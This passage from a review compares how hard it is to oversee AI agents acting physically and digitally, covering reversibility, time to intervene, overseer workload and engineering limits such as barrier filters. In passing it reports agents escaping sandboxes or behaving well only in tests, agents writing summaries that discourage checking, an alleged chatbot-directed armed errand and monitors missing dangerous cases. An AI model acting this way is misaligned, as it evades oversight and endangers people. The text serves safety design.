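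One objection is that many digital actions can't be undone either. Once a customer has read an email, deleting it from the server makes no difference. The owner of a leaked file may never find every copy, and a payment may be recoverable only if the recipient or a bank agrees to return it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that a rollback needs a safe state to return to, which may not exist after an agent has taken irreversible actions. It adds that an automatic shut-off works only if someone has anticipated what should trigger it. One of its examples is an Anthropic agent that ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal. The agent's instructions were digital, but it lost over $1,000, ordered live fish and gave away a games console that restoring a backup would not have recovered.

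The objection shows that exact copies and perfect undo exist only inside systems that the overseer controls. Lee's sandbox protects people while the agent is writing code, but not once it emails a customer. This weakens the claim that physical actions are always harder to oversee, but an overseer can still exactly undo much less of a warehouse robot's work than of a coding agent's. A coding agent can often do weeks of useful work before any of it leaves the sandbox, while a warehouse robot has to move real boxes to stack even one shelf.

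The view also rests on premises about what an overseer can know. A harmful laboratory procedure may consist of steps that look just like harmless ones, some consequences may be too remote for anyone to foresee, and a faulty or altered sensor may give normal readings when something is wrong. If these premises are true, better brakes and fences would not be enough, because the overseer might never realise there was a reason to use them.

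### What would change the defenders' minds

Some defenders of this view say certain findings would weaken it. One is field evidence that training alone keeps robots safe in unfamiliar conditions and under deliberate attack, which would make a separate safety layer around the model less necessary. Another is a simulator that reliably predicts whether real hardware will be safe. Sun and colleagues made some progress toward this by running their monitor on a real humanoid robot, but only on a known task in a known environment.

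The defenders would also reconsider if existing standards could be extended to machines run by neural networks, with an accepted way of certifying how likely they are to fail. That has not happened for humanoids. Ding and colleagues think a monitor like Sun's can reduce the risk of a fall but does not by itself supply the evidence a certifier needs. Fleets would be less of a special problem if existing tools for groups of software agents could handle the interactions between robots with better perception.

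The last finding on the list would be that models can learn to recognize an action's purpose from what they see and hear, without being told it. For example, force that breaks a rib may save a patient's life during chest compressions, but in a fight it is an assault. If models could learn to tell such cases apart, the defenders would attribute the difficulty to a shortage of data rather than a limit on what sensors can convey. More cases of robots failing unnoticed would strengthen their view that physical actions are harder to oversee, as would jailbreaks that carry over from one robot to another.

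These findings all concern physical machines, but changes in software agents could also affect the comparison. If those agents learned to break out of sandboxes, or to behave well only during test runs, digital actions would lose much of their advantage, though physical actions would be no easier to oversee than before.

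## The view that reversibility and stakes matter more than the medium

Both of the previous cases have exceptions. A robot can put a box back where it found it, but nobody can unsend an email that a customer has read. People who hold a third view think such exceptions suggest that actions should be sorted by reversibility, stakes and checkability rather than by whether they are physical or digital. Reversibility is how fully and quickly someone can restore the earlier state, and with how much effort or expense. Checkability is how easily and reliably an overseer can find out whether the result is right. Making a payment that no bank will return and cutting a steel plate then deserve the same oversight if a mistake in either would be equally harmful and equally hard to spot.

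*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on how agents should hand work to each other and to people, lists eleven characteristics of a task and argues that oversight should vary with them. The list includes reversibility, verifiability and criticality (roughly, stakes), but not the medium. The paper's examples of irreversible tasks are all digital: making a financial trade, deleting a database and emailing someone outside the organisation.

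The properties have to be judged together, because being able to undo an action helps little if nobody notices that it was wrong. Suppose a wrong action does £10,000 of damage if nobody steps in, and costs £100 to undo in time. If checks catch nine in ten wrong actions in time, the average one costs £1,090 (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10,000). If they catch only one in ten, the average rises to £9,010, almost as much as if nobody could undo the action. Open-ended research, which Tomašev and colleagues give as an example of work that is costly to verify, has this problem because someone has to discover that a conclusion is wrong before they can withdraw it.

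### The Singapore Consensus on human oversight

A version of this approach has wide backing. The 2026 Singapore Consensus drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and in its companion report on AI agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out ten principles. Under the last, on human oversight, people make decisions at set points, "calibrated to the risk, reversibility, and sensitivity of the action", because nobody can approve every step of a long task. Overseers can also monitor an agent as it works, review finished actions in batches, or have other AI systems help them. They can supervise an agent less closely once it proves reliable.

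Bengio and colleagues also describe guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority that lists four triggers for human approval: high stakes, an irreversible action, unusual behaviour by the agent, and a boundary set by the user. Neither the principle nor the guidance distinguishes physical actions from digital ones. This supports the third view less than it seems to, because the companion report's examples are nearly all software agents, and its contributors had little reason to compare them with robots.

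The practical argument for requiring approval for only some actions is that people who must confirm everything soon stop reading the requests. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified 998,481 randomly sampled agent actions and judged only 0.8% to be irreversible. At 30 seconds per action, a person would need more than 8,300 hours to review the whole sample, but about 67 hours to review only those classified as irreversible. However, Claude judged each action on its own, so it could have missed a series of reversible steps that together did something irreversible.

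The same study suggests that risk isn't closely tied to whether an action is physical or digital. On a scale from 1 to 10, Claude rated the risk of moving sodium and other reactive chemicals around laboratories at 4.8 on average. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4, and building hidden backdoors to steal digital keys scored 6.0. These comparisons are rough, since Anthropic could not tell which actions were real and suspects that many of the riskiest were tests.

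### Five environments compared

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on AI agents, compares what an overseer can learn in different environments and which controls each one needs. The table summarizes this comparison. Zhu and Cai think developers should evaluate these controls, but current systems may lack them.

| Where the AI acts | What can show success | What may stay hidden | Suggested controls |
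|---|---|---|---|
| Software sandbox | Returned data, a trace that others can replay | Effects outside the sandbox's records | Strict command formats, lists of permitted actions |
| Live website or computer | Account records, receipts | Other users, remote rules, planted instructions | Narrow access rights, confirmations |
| Work given to another agent or a person | A signed result, evidence of the work | The worker's competence, motives and private actions | A limited brief, a budget, a way to settle disputes |
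| Simulated world | Readings of the full simulated state | Mismatches with the real world | Tests under unfamiliar conditions |
| Robot or laboratory | Independent sensors, physical inspection | Wear, contamination, people out of view | Safety cut-offs, staged trials, an emergency stop |

Zhu and Cai draw the most important line within digital work, even though the rows look like a list of media. The line separates a copy of a website that testers can reset, where they know everyone an action could affect, from a live account, where cancelling a booking or posting a message changes things for other people. They put shared social settings alongside physical ones at the far end of their scale because effects in both are hard to reverse. They also suggest that a laboratory system restricted to approved procedures might deserve more trust than a software agent with unrestricted network access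 and passwords.

Bengio and colleagues want whoever controls an agent's environment to be able to stop the agent and reverse its effects. When an action can't be reversed, a person has to decide whether to allow it before the agent acts. Zhu and Cai call a request for approval after an irreversible action "notification rather than control".

### An agent orders a custom material

Mixed actions are a good test of the third view, because sorting by medium does not settle how to oversee them.

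Suppose a laboratory agent orders a polymer made to its own recipe. The laboratory can hold the order for approval or restrict what the agent may buy. Zhu and Cai recommend writing such restrictions into the software as permitted operations, spending caps and time limits, because an instruction like "run the experiment" does not specify how much of a chemical the agent may use. The supplier can then check the order before making anything. Bengio and colleagues list screening of commercial DNA orders as a research priority, and such screening can work even when the buyer's own checks have failed. Laboratory staff have a last chance to intervene when the parcel arrives.

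Here the digital part is easier to watch. A chemist can read an order in a minute, but confirming what is in a vial takes an instrument and a trained person. The order is also the last point at which a mistake costs little, since the supplier probably can't resell a polymer made for one customer. But checking orders one at a time could miss an agent buying ingredients from several suppliers, none of whom would see the full list. The laboratory could see it, but only if someone reviewed its purchases together.

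### An agent changes a set point in a water plant

Suppose an agent at a water plant raises the chlorine set point, the level an automatic controller tries to maintain, from 1 milligram per litre to 10, double the World Health Organization's guideline value. The controller could reject anything above a fixed maximum, or the plant could require a second person to approve large changes. If the change got through, an instrument measuring the outgoing water could close a valve. Zhu and Cai argue that cut-offs like this should keep working even if the model or the network fails.

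A change this large is easiest to catch in the digital part, because software can compare the number 10 with the permitted range before the pump responds. But the set point is only a target. If the dosing pump sticks open, the set point will still be 1 while the water contains far more chlorine, and an overseer would need to measure the water to find out. The overseer therefore needs to check both the set point and the chlorine level in the water.

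A command correctly labelled "reversible" when it is issued can also become irreversible as its effects spread. An operator can reset the chlorine setting in a second, but that doesn't remove chlorine from water the plant has already treated. If the plant's tank holds 500,000 litres and 250,000 litres leave every hour, overdosed water will reach the outlet within two hours, or sooner if it mixes with the water ahead of it. After that, the operator can flush the pipes but can't recover water that people have already drunk.

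### A chatbot asks a person to run an errand

An AI can also act through people. Zhu and Cai describe RentAHuman, a marketplace where an agent can search for workers, post a paid task and release the money after checking evidence that the task was done. They cite a study of 303 tasks on the site, 99 of which came through channels built for software. The study found tasks involving impersonation, fraud and reconnaissance, although one snapshot of one marketplace can't show how common these are elsewhere. The site could screen the task or hold the payment, and the worker could refuse, but once the worker sets off, the overseer may have only the worker's account of what happened.

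The lawsuit over Google's Gemini and the truck near Miami's airport, mentioned in the previous section, describes an unpaid version of this. O'Brien (2026), in *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*, reports that Joel Gavalas brought the suit over the death of his son Jonathan. According to the suit, Jonathan believed that Gemini was conscious, and he carried knives on the errand in September 2025. He took his own life a few days later. Google said that it was reviewing the claims, that it designed Gemini not to encourage violence or self-harm, and that the chatbot had repeatedly referred Jonathan to a crisis hotline.

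If the allegations are true, the digital part was much easier to watch. The Miami Herald reports that the errand involved a 90-minute drive to a real storage centre, which left time to intervene, but only for someone who knew about the conversation. A guard at the storage centre might have noticed an armed man without learning why he had come. Google's systems carried the whole exchange. According to Black Enterprise's *Lawsuit Blames Google’s Gemini For Guiding Man In Failed ‘Mass Casualty’ Plot*, his account drew 38 flags for sensitive content in five weeks, but Google never cut it off. The family's lawyer told O'Brien that it was unclear whether human reviewers received the most alarming conversations. Google may therefore have partly noticed the problem but failed to correct it.

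### The medium as a first guess

Defenders of the original distinction reply that the medium still predicts the properties that matter. All three mixed actions partly support them, because each became irreversible in its physical part: when the supplier started work, when the water left the plant, and when a person acted. Zhu and Cai also consider software easier to roll back and inspect. Anthropic suggests that people may keep approving each step for longer in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

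Anthropic's figure of 0.8% also fits this reply, because nearly half of the actions in its sample were software engineering. But supporting the reply fully would also require a separate figure for physical actions, which Anthropic did not publish.

The medium also has a practical advantage, because an overseer can usually identify it at a glance. Reversibility can depend on details that nobody has looked up, such as which of Railway's two interfaces received the PocketOS deletion. If the agent had labeled its own actions, it might well have marked that deletion as safe. Sorting actions by reversibility works only if someone other than the agent labels them, and does so correctly.

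### A box on a shelf and a published model

A warehouse robot that moves a sealed box of paper from one shelf to another can move it back, little depends on the move, and a camera can confirm where the box is. An overseer who assumed the move was hard to undo because it was physical would perhaps require one unnecessary approval. That assumption has some basis, because only the planned move is reversible. If the robot drops the box on someone's foot, the injury can't be undone by moving the box back. By contrast, a botched edit to a saved document is usually as easy to reverse as a good one.

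An agent might publish the weights of a powerful AI model, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. This is an ordinary file upload, but deleting the file would not remove the copies that other people had downloaded. Bengio and colleagues warn that the risks of such a model spread irreversibly after release, and that its safeguards are relatively easy to remove. An overseer who assumed that the upload could be undone because it was digital could fail to require approval beforehand.

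The guess is wrong both times, but the second mistake does far more harm. It is reasonable to examine an action more closely because it is physical, but not to examine one less closely because it is digital, unless its effects stay inside a system that the overseer can restore.

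## Whether slow actions give people time to step in

Slowness helps an overseer only when it leaves enough time to respond. As an inequality, the condition is:

detection time + decision time + stopping time < time to harm

Detection time runs from the start of the fault until the overseer notices it. Decision time is how long the overseer then takes to work out a response, and stopping time is how long the machine or process takes to reach a safe state. Time to harm also runs from the start of the fault.

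### From a robot arm to a cell culture

A robot arm moving at one metre per second that veers towards a hand 30 centimetres away reaches it in 0.3 seconds. Someone who is expecting a signal takes about a quarter of a second to press a button, which leaves the arm almost no time to brake. At 0.25 metres per second, a traditional speed limit for robots that a person is programming at close range, the arm takes 1.2 seconds. An alert person with a thumb on the button might stop it in time, but only if the arm brakes quickly. The Siemens humanoid took up to 1.1 seconds to stop, which would leave the person as little as 0.1 seconds to react.

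Cars in traffic leave little more time, and connection delay takes up some of what a remote overseer has. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on the people who assist driverless vehicles from a distance, says dangerous situations can arise within tenths of a second. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels 8.7 metres at 65 miles per hour and 1.3 metres at 10 miles per hour.

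Companies design around this limit. Seven of them, including the driverless-truck company Aurora (2026), described their remote assistance in letters to Markey. Tesla lets its operators drive a car directly only as a last resort, and at no more than 10 miles per hour. Waymo wrote that its agents answer a car's requests in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that these requests are not meant for avoiding collisions, which the car has to do itself.

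An overheating reaction can leave much more time, but the time shrinks as the temperature rises. Chemical engineers estimate how long an uncooled reaction takes to run away with the formula

t = cRT² / (qE)

Here c is the mixture's heat capacity, R is the gas constant, T is the absolute temperature, q is the heat released per second by each kilogram, and E is the activation energy, which determines how sharply the reaction speeds up as it warms. A mixture at 100 °C that releases 10 watts per kilogram, with a heat capacity of 2,000 joules per kilogram per degree and an activation energy of 100 kilojoules per mole, has about 39 minutes. The same mixture has about 17.5 minutes at 110 °C and about four at 130 °C.

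The alarm's temperature setting therefore matters as much as the speed of the reaction. An alarm at 110 °C gives a technician time to walk over and restore the cooling, while one at 130 °C may not. At first the temperature rises by only about 0.3 °C a minute, so a person glancing at the display could easily mistake this for ordinary drift.

Cell cultures are slower still, and some run for weeks. Many human cell lines divide about once a day, so staff who find that an agent has left out a nutrient may have a day or more to add it. But a contaminating bacterium that divides every 20 minutes can have a billion descendants in ten hours, so a culture that looked clear in the evening may be ruined by morning.

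Physical actions can therefore take anywhere from a fraction of a second to weeks to cause harm, and some harm emerges only years later. Digital actions fall within the same range. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, thirty times as long as the robot arm took to reach the hand.

### Forty slow instruments

Even when each action leaves enough time to step in, a large number of actions can overwhelm the people watching. Suppose a laboratory has 40 instruments, each generating three queries an hour, and a person needs two minutes to deal with each query. The 120 queries an hour would take 240 minutes of attention, so four people would have to work on them without a break.

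Four people would not be enough in practice. Queries arrive irregularly, and staff can't save idle minutes from a lull for the next rush, so the backlog would keep growing. If queries arrive at random and vary in length, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of about 66 seconds with five people and 17 seconds with six. The left side of the condition has to include this wait.

Those averages assume that the instruments raise their queries independently. If a power dip triggers queries from all 40 at once, five people need 16 minutes to clear the queue. The last instruments wait 14 minutes before anyone looks at them, and one of those could be heating the mixture that has four minutes left.

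Switching between machines also takes time. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote control for automated vehicles at road works, lists this switching time among the open questions about how many vehicles one operator can manage. If a technician needs an extra 30 seconds to recall what each instrument was doing, the 240 minutes become 300, and the laboratory needs a fifth person even with no time to spare.

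### Seventy agents and three thousand cars

Driverless taxis provide the best public figures on how many machines companies assign to each person. Waymo's *Advice, not control* reports about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 cars per agent. The fleet has grown since. Waymo recalled about 4,500 cars in November, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). That would be about 64 cars per agent if Waymo had hired no more agents.

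These ratios don't show how many cars each person constantly watches, because some cars are parked at any given time and an agent takes the next request from anywhere in the fleet instead of monitoring a fixed group. Waymo treats its own ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential and declined to give it at a hearing in San Francisco in March, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

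Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, according to a commentary on Human Progress, though they have since loosened the rule. The commentary takes Waymo's much higher number of cars per operator as proof that its cars handle the vast majority of situations alone. That is plausible, but the ratio doesn't show how busy the agents are. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 people working without pause could answer 8,400 an hour, or 2.8 per car in a fleet of 3,000. People outside the companies don't know whether the cars send far fewer requests than that, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often people help.

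During the blackout of December 2025, many people who needed a stalled Waymo car moved could not get through to the company. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) cites Waymo's own count of 829 cars in the affected area and 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes. In 96% of those stoppages, the car eventually drove on without anyone having to fetch it. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, which took two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stalled car also delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

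Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle specialist, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The distinction matters for the comparison with digital actions because even a stationary car needs someone free to deal with it. Most of the stoppages did no lasting harm, but the ambulance crew had to wait because the people who could have cleared its way were busy elsewhere.

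### Attention and taking over

The calculations so far assume that an overseer who is present is also alert. The psychologist Norman Mackworth tested whether people stay alert in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Volunteers watched a pointer tick around a blank dial for two hours and pressed a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance, which it did 12 times every half-hour. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. The task was duller than most laboratory work, but it resembles watching a temperature display that almost always shows a normal reading.

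Someone who notices a problem still has to take over. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton put 26 drivers in a simulated car that drove itself along a motorway at 70 miles per hour, then asked them to resume control when they felt ready. The median driver took about 4.6 seconds after watching the road and 6.1 seconds after reading. The slowest took almost 26 seconds, enough time for the car to travel about 800 metres. People respond faster in an emergency, and earlier studies found an average of about three seconds. But a designer who plans for the average gives drivers who are slower than average too little time.

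To manage fatigue, May Mobility gives its remote-assistance agents a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, while Aurora uses 12-hour day or night shifts with breaks away from the desk. On May Mobility's schedule, the laboratory's 240 minutes of attention would require about 4.5 people instead of four, again without any spare capacity.

Rest may not be enough if overseeing a system makes people worse at it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They say overseers get into the habit of approving requests unread, and that people who no longer do a task themselves become worse at judging it. The paper builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is for the rare times it fails.

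Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to write smooth summaries that discourage checking. In response to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise an action within a plan already under way.

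This is a position paper with no experiment of its own, and much of its evidence comes from people working with text and code. A technician who handles real samples every day may keep more of the relevant skill than a programmer who only reads an agent's output. But that advantage would fade in a self-driving laboratory, where the aim is for machines to do all the handling.

Having enough time also doesn't guarantee a good decision. According to School Bus Fleet, a Waymo car in Austin sent a remote agent the question, "Is this a school bus with active signals?" Markey's office, citing the federal investigation, reports that the agent answered incorrectly and the car illegally passed the bus while its stop sign was extended. The car followed the agent's answer even though Waymo's cars can reject bad advice.

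### What automated monitors must get right

Software could ease the workload problem by handling the routine cases. It doesn't tire, and it can respond within milliseconds. For the robot arm, only software or physical limits built into the machine can act fast enough. If the software resolved nine in ten of the laboratory's queries, 12 an hour would remain, and one person could answer them in 24 minutes.

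Driverless cars already work partly this way. Waymo reports that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before a human agent answers. KrASIA's *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job* describes a hailstorm in Beijing in September 2025, when cars run by the Chinese company Pony.ai pulled over by themselves. That had to happen within seconds, but the remaining work could wait for a remote assistant, who spent several hours checking that each car had stopped safely and phoning the passengers.

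This works only if the monitor recognises which cases are not routine. Suppose one in a thousand of the laboratory's queries is dangerous and the monitor passes 95% of the dangerous ones on to a person. The instruments run day and night and raise 2,880 queries a day, so the monitor would wrongly dismiss a dangerous one about once a week. It could catch more by passing on more harmless queries too, but each of those takes two minutes of somebody's time.

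Unfamiliar situations are harder to oversee, because a system that misreads a scene may not request help. Waymo's November recall followed 11 cases in which its cars entered closed freeway lanes, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that a car may then keep driving there. Infobae adds that three of the cases happened on one day, three days after Waymo had changed where its cars operate to reduce their exposure to such closures. Nobody was hurt. Even a large remote staff can't help when a car mistakes a closed lane for an open one, unless something else alerts them.

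A monitor also has to handle the most urgent requests first. Taking requests in the order they arrive could leave the overheating flask behind 39 instruments that need only a new box of pipette tips. Since the blackout, Waymo has told San Francisco's supervisors that it has created a form of triage for operational problems, according to SFCTA.

A machine that asks for approval needs a way to stay safe while it waits for a response. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe if no one answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. A reaction that makes its own heat needs cooling that continues without anyone's approval, because otherwise the wait uses up the time left before harm occurs.

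Test scores make it easy to overestimate how long an agent can go without supervision. Researchers often measure ability by a time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that a system completes half the time. Zhu and Cai point out that this is not how long someone can safely leave the agent alone. An agent that succeeds at half of day-long tasks may still fail in the first minute of one.

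As a monitor improves, the cases it leaves to people become more unusual. At the driverless-car company Motional, unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%, because its cars can now get around them. If the laboratory's 12 remaining queries an hour are the difficult ones and take ten minutes each, they would keep two people busy without a break. Those two would also have lost the easy cases they used to practise on.

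Mitchell and colleagues recommend, among other remedies, regular work without AI assistance and deliberate errors that test whether a reviewer is still checking. Three planted errors an hour, at two minutes each, would take up six minutes of every hour in the laboratory. A technician who missed them could take a break or move to another task.

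## Limits on motion, force and heat that hold whatever the AI intends

A tired technician or a mistaken monitor matters less when the machine cannot do serious harm. An overseer can sometimes ensure this without understanding the AI, by choosing a machine whose worst case is tolerable. The 300-watt hot plate from earlier sections can warm half a litre of water by up to 8.6 °C a minute. A 30-watt plate can warm it by only about 0.9 °C a minute, and the temperature stops rising once the flask loses 30 watts to the room. Both limits on the smaller plate hold whatever the agent intends, even if every sensor in the room has failed.

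A plate that weak would need more than an hour to heat the water from 20 to 80 °C, if it got there at all. Engineers therefore usually install more power than is safe in every situation and make the limit depend on conditions such as how hot the flask is or how close a person stands. The machine can then do more work, but the overseer has to rely on measurements of those conditions.

### How far a robot must stay from a person

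ISO published a limit of this kind for industrial robots in 2016, in a technical specification called ISO/TS 15066. Its "protective separation distance" is the shortest permissible distance between a person and any moving, hazardous part of the robot. It works like the light-curtain distance at Siemens, but also counts the robot's own movement and errors in measurement. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out the formula, which in slightly simpler notation is

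S = H + R + B + C + Z

H is how far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops. R is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and B is how far it moves while braking. C is the same allowance for reaching in as at Siemens, and it depends on the sensor. For a light curtain that can detect objects 30 millimetres across, the formula that Ding and colleagues used for their humanoid gives a C of 128 millimetres. Z covers errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

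For example, a person might walk at 1.6 metres per second, the specification's default, towards a robot moving at 1 metre per second. The robot needs 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to stop, and in those 0.4 seconds the person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres. The robot travels 0.1 metres before it brakes and 0.15 metres while braking. With 0.2 metres for C and Z together, the total is 0.64 + 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 1.09 metres.

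No term in the sum refers to the AI's plans, but any of them can be wrong. If worn brakes double the stopping time and the braking distance, the robot needs 1.72 metres. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes a walking speed of 0.8 metres per second because its working space is small. In the example, that assumption would shorten the distance to 0.77 metres, which is 32 centimetres too short for a person walking at 1.6 metres per second.

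Factories often enforce the rule with a laser scanner. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes robot cells in which the scanner monitors an outer warning field and an inner protective field. The robot slows in proportion to how far a person has moved through the warning field, and stops when they reach the protective field. If the protective field ends at 1.09 metres and the warning field at 2.09, the robot runs at half speed when a person is at 1.59 metres.

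Himmelsbach and colleagues want to let robots work closer to driverless carts than to people, since hitting a cart does only financial damage. This would save time, but the system would have to tell a cart from a person. They tested thermal cameras, which could detect a person up to four metres away, and noted that clothing and helmets weaken the heat signal. The system might therefore mistake a worker in heavy protective clothing for a cart. The original rule avoids that risk by treating everything that approaches as a person.

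ISO (2025) has since moved most of the specification into ISO 10218-2, its safety standard for complete robot installations. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the old and new texts and found that the distance formulas are now in a binding annex. The new edition also requires installers to assess cyber threats and to protect safety settings against unauthorised changes, for example with checksums that reveal an altered value. The 2011 edition did not cover cybersecurity. The new requirements matter here because a limit can hold regardless of the AI's intentions only if the AI cannot change it.

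### How hard a robot may touch someone

Some robots work too close to people to keep a metre away. The standard offers them another method, power and force limiting, which permits contact but caps how severe it can be. As *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains, the cap applies to the energy that a collision passes to the person, and engineers convert it into a speed limit. If the body part acts like a spring of stiffness k and can take a force F, the limit is

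v = F / √(mk)

Here m combines the moving mass of the robot with the mass of the body part (1/m is the sum of 1 over each mass). Suppose a person's torso can take 250 newtons and has a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a mass of 40 kilograms. A robot with a moving mass of 10 kilograms may then touch it at up to 0.56 metres per second. If the robot picks up a load that doubles its moving mass, the limit drops to 0.43 metres per second, so a controller that does not account for the load will allow contact that exceeds 250 newtons.

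Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 standard lists force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body and requires installers of such robots to measure contact forces. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a lawsuit in which a former safety engineer at the robot maker Figure AI alleged that its humanoids could strike with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. Strong robots need a cap on force or speed that is separate from the model, because otherwise only the model's good behaviour would prevent them from injuring people.

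A robot's safety also depends on what it is holding. A robot arm that meets all force limits with an empty gripper may not meet them while holding a screwdriver. ISO contrasts a hot metal bolt, which is small but harmful, with a large, harmless box of tissues. It avoids the term "collaborative robot" in its new standard because an installer can verify only the whole application, including the object and the task, as safe to share with people.

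### Control barrier functions

Stopping whenever someone comes near is a blunt response. A control barrier function lets a machine keep working and restricts it more and more as it approaches the edge of its safe set. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the safe set with a function h of the machine's state. The value of h is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. In a common version, a command is acceptable if

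dh/dt ≥ −γh

where dh/dt is how fast h changes and γ, the gain, is a positive number that the engineer chooses. Far from the edge, h is large and may fall quickly. Close to the edge it may fall only slowly, and on the edge it may not fall at all.

A filter between the AI and the motors or heaters applies this rule. It searches for the acceptable command closest to the one the AI sent, so acceptable commands pass through unchanged. Ames and colleagues call this approach "minimally invasive".

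Suppose a heater must keep a liquid at or below 80 °C. Then h is 80 − T, where T is the liquid's temperature in °C, and with a gain of 0.1 per minute the rule lets the temperature rise by at most 0.1 × (80 − T) degrees per minute. At 70 °C, that is 1 °C per minute, so the filter would reduce a request for 3 °C per minute to 1 and leave a request for 0.5 unchanged. At 79 °C, the limit is only 0.1 °C per minute. If the AI started at 70 °C and always used its full allowance, the liquid would reach 76.3 °C after ten minutes and get ever closer to 80 °C without passing it. A higher gain would let the AI heat the liquid faster at first, but would leave less time to react if something went wrong.

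The central theorem is that a system which starts inside the safe set and always obeys the rule stays inside. The mathematician Mitio Nagumo showed in the 1940s that checking the system's direction on the edge of the set is enough. Applying a rule throughout the set also makes the machine slow down before it reaches the edge, and steers it back if noise pushes it out. At 82 °C, for example, h is −2, so the rule requires the temperature to fall back toward the limit by at least 0.2 °C per minute.

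### What the filter has to know

Now suppose the thermometer reads 70 °C but the liquid is already at 80 °C. The filter still allows a rise of 1 °C per minute when it should allow none. If the thermometer keeps reading 10 °C too low, the liquid can reach 86.3 °C after ten minutes and eventually approach 90 °C. The reading never passes 80 °C, so the rule for returning to the safe set never takes effect.

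Engineers can allow for a known error by tightening the limit, just as the separation rule adds a margin for errors in position. If the thermometer is accurate to within 2 °C, a limit of 78 °C on the reading keeps the liquid at or below 80 °C. But they have to know how large the error can be, and the error from a faulty or altered sensor may exceed any margin they chose.

The filter also depends on an accurate model of how the liquid will respond. Suppose the liquid is half a litre of a watery mixture, and a reaction in it gives off 100 watts that the model leaves out. Even if the filter blocks every heating command, the mixture will warm by about 2.9 °C per minute and go from 70 to 80 °C in about three and a half minutes. Strictly, h is then no longer a control barrier function, because the definition requires that in every state the machine has at least one command that satisfies the rule.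 The laboratory would need cooling that can remove at least 100 watts, and somebody has to check that before the reaction starts.

Finally, the theorem assumes that the filter acts continuously. If it checks the heater only every 15 minutes, it may let the liquid warm from 70 °C at 1 °C per minute, which would bring it to 85 °C by the next check. With a gain of 0.1 per minute, the filter must check at least every ten minutes to keep the liquid from overshooting.

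### Filters on robot arms

Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, turned the separation rule into a barrier function for an industrial arm. Their controller uses the person's measured acceleration, rather than an assumed constant walking speed, to predict how close the person and the arm will come while the arm brakes. In a 15,000-second simulation using the same recorded human movements, the arm completed 789 laps of its task with their preferred controller, compared with 41 with a standard industrial speed limiter.

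The comparison shows how much a cautious limit can reduce the amount of work done, and why a factory might want to relax one. But when the faster controller was tested on a real arm, the arm was sometimes inside the minimum distance and still moving towards the person, because the person had approached faster than the arm could reverse. Parma and colleagues conclude that their method "mathematically guarantees safety", but the guarantee depends on how accurately the controller predicts the person's movement. They suggest a larger safety margin for such cases, which would slow the work down again.

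Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, added a filter to π0.5, a robot foundation model, without retraining it. Their system maps obstacles using depth sensors and calculates a function h that is zero on every obstacle's surface and positive in free space. The filter protects the whole arm and whatever the gripper is holding. On the real robot, the filter runs 150 times a second and the model sends a new plan 10 times a second, so the filter can respond to a moving hand between plans.

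In 1,600 simulated runs, the filter raised the share without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%, leaving about 140 runs with one. Wilkinson and colleagues say the filter cannot protect against obstacles that the sensors never see or objects that slip in the gripper, and attribute other collisions to a quirk of the simulator. With the filter, the robot also completed slightly more of its tasks overall, although its success rate in one group of tasks fell from 49.5% to 39%. In a test on a real robot, the filter kept the arm clear of a person and a ball that repeatedly got in the way while the robot twice moved a banana. Wilkinson and colleagues add that a fast enough obstacle would defeat the filter, because the map would lag behind or the arm could not move away in time.

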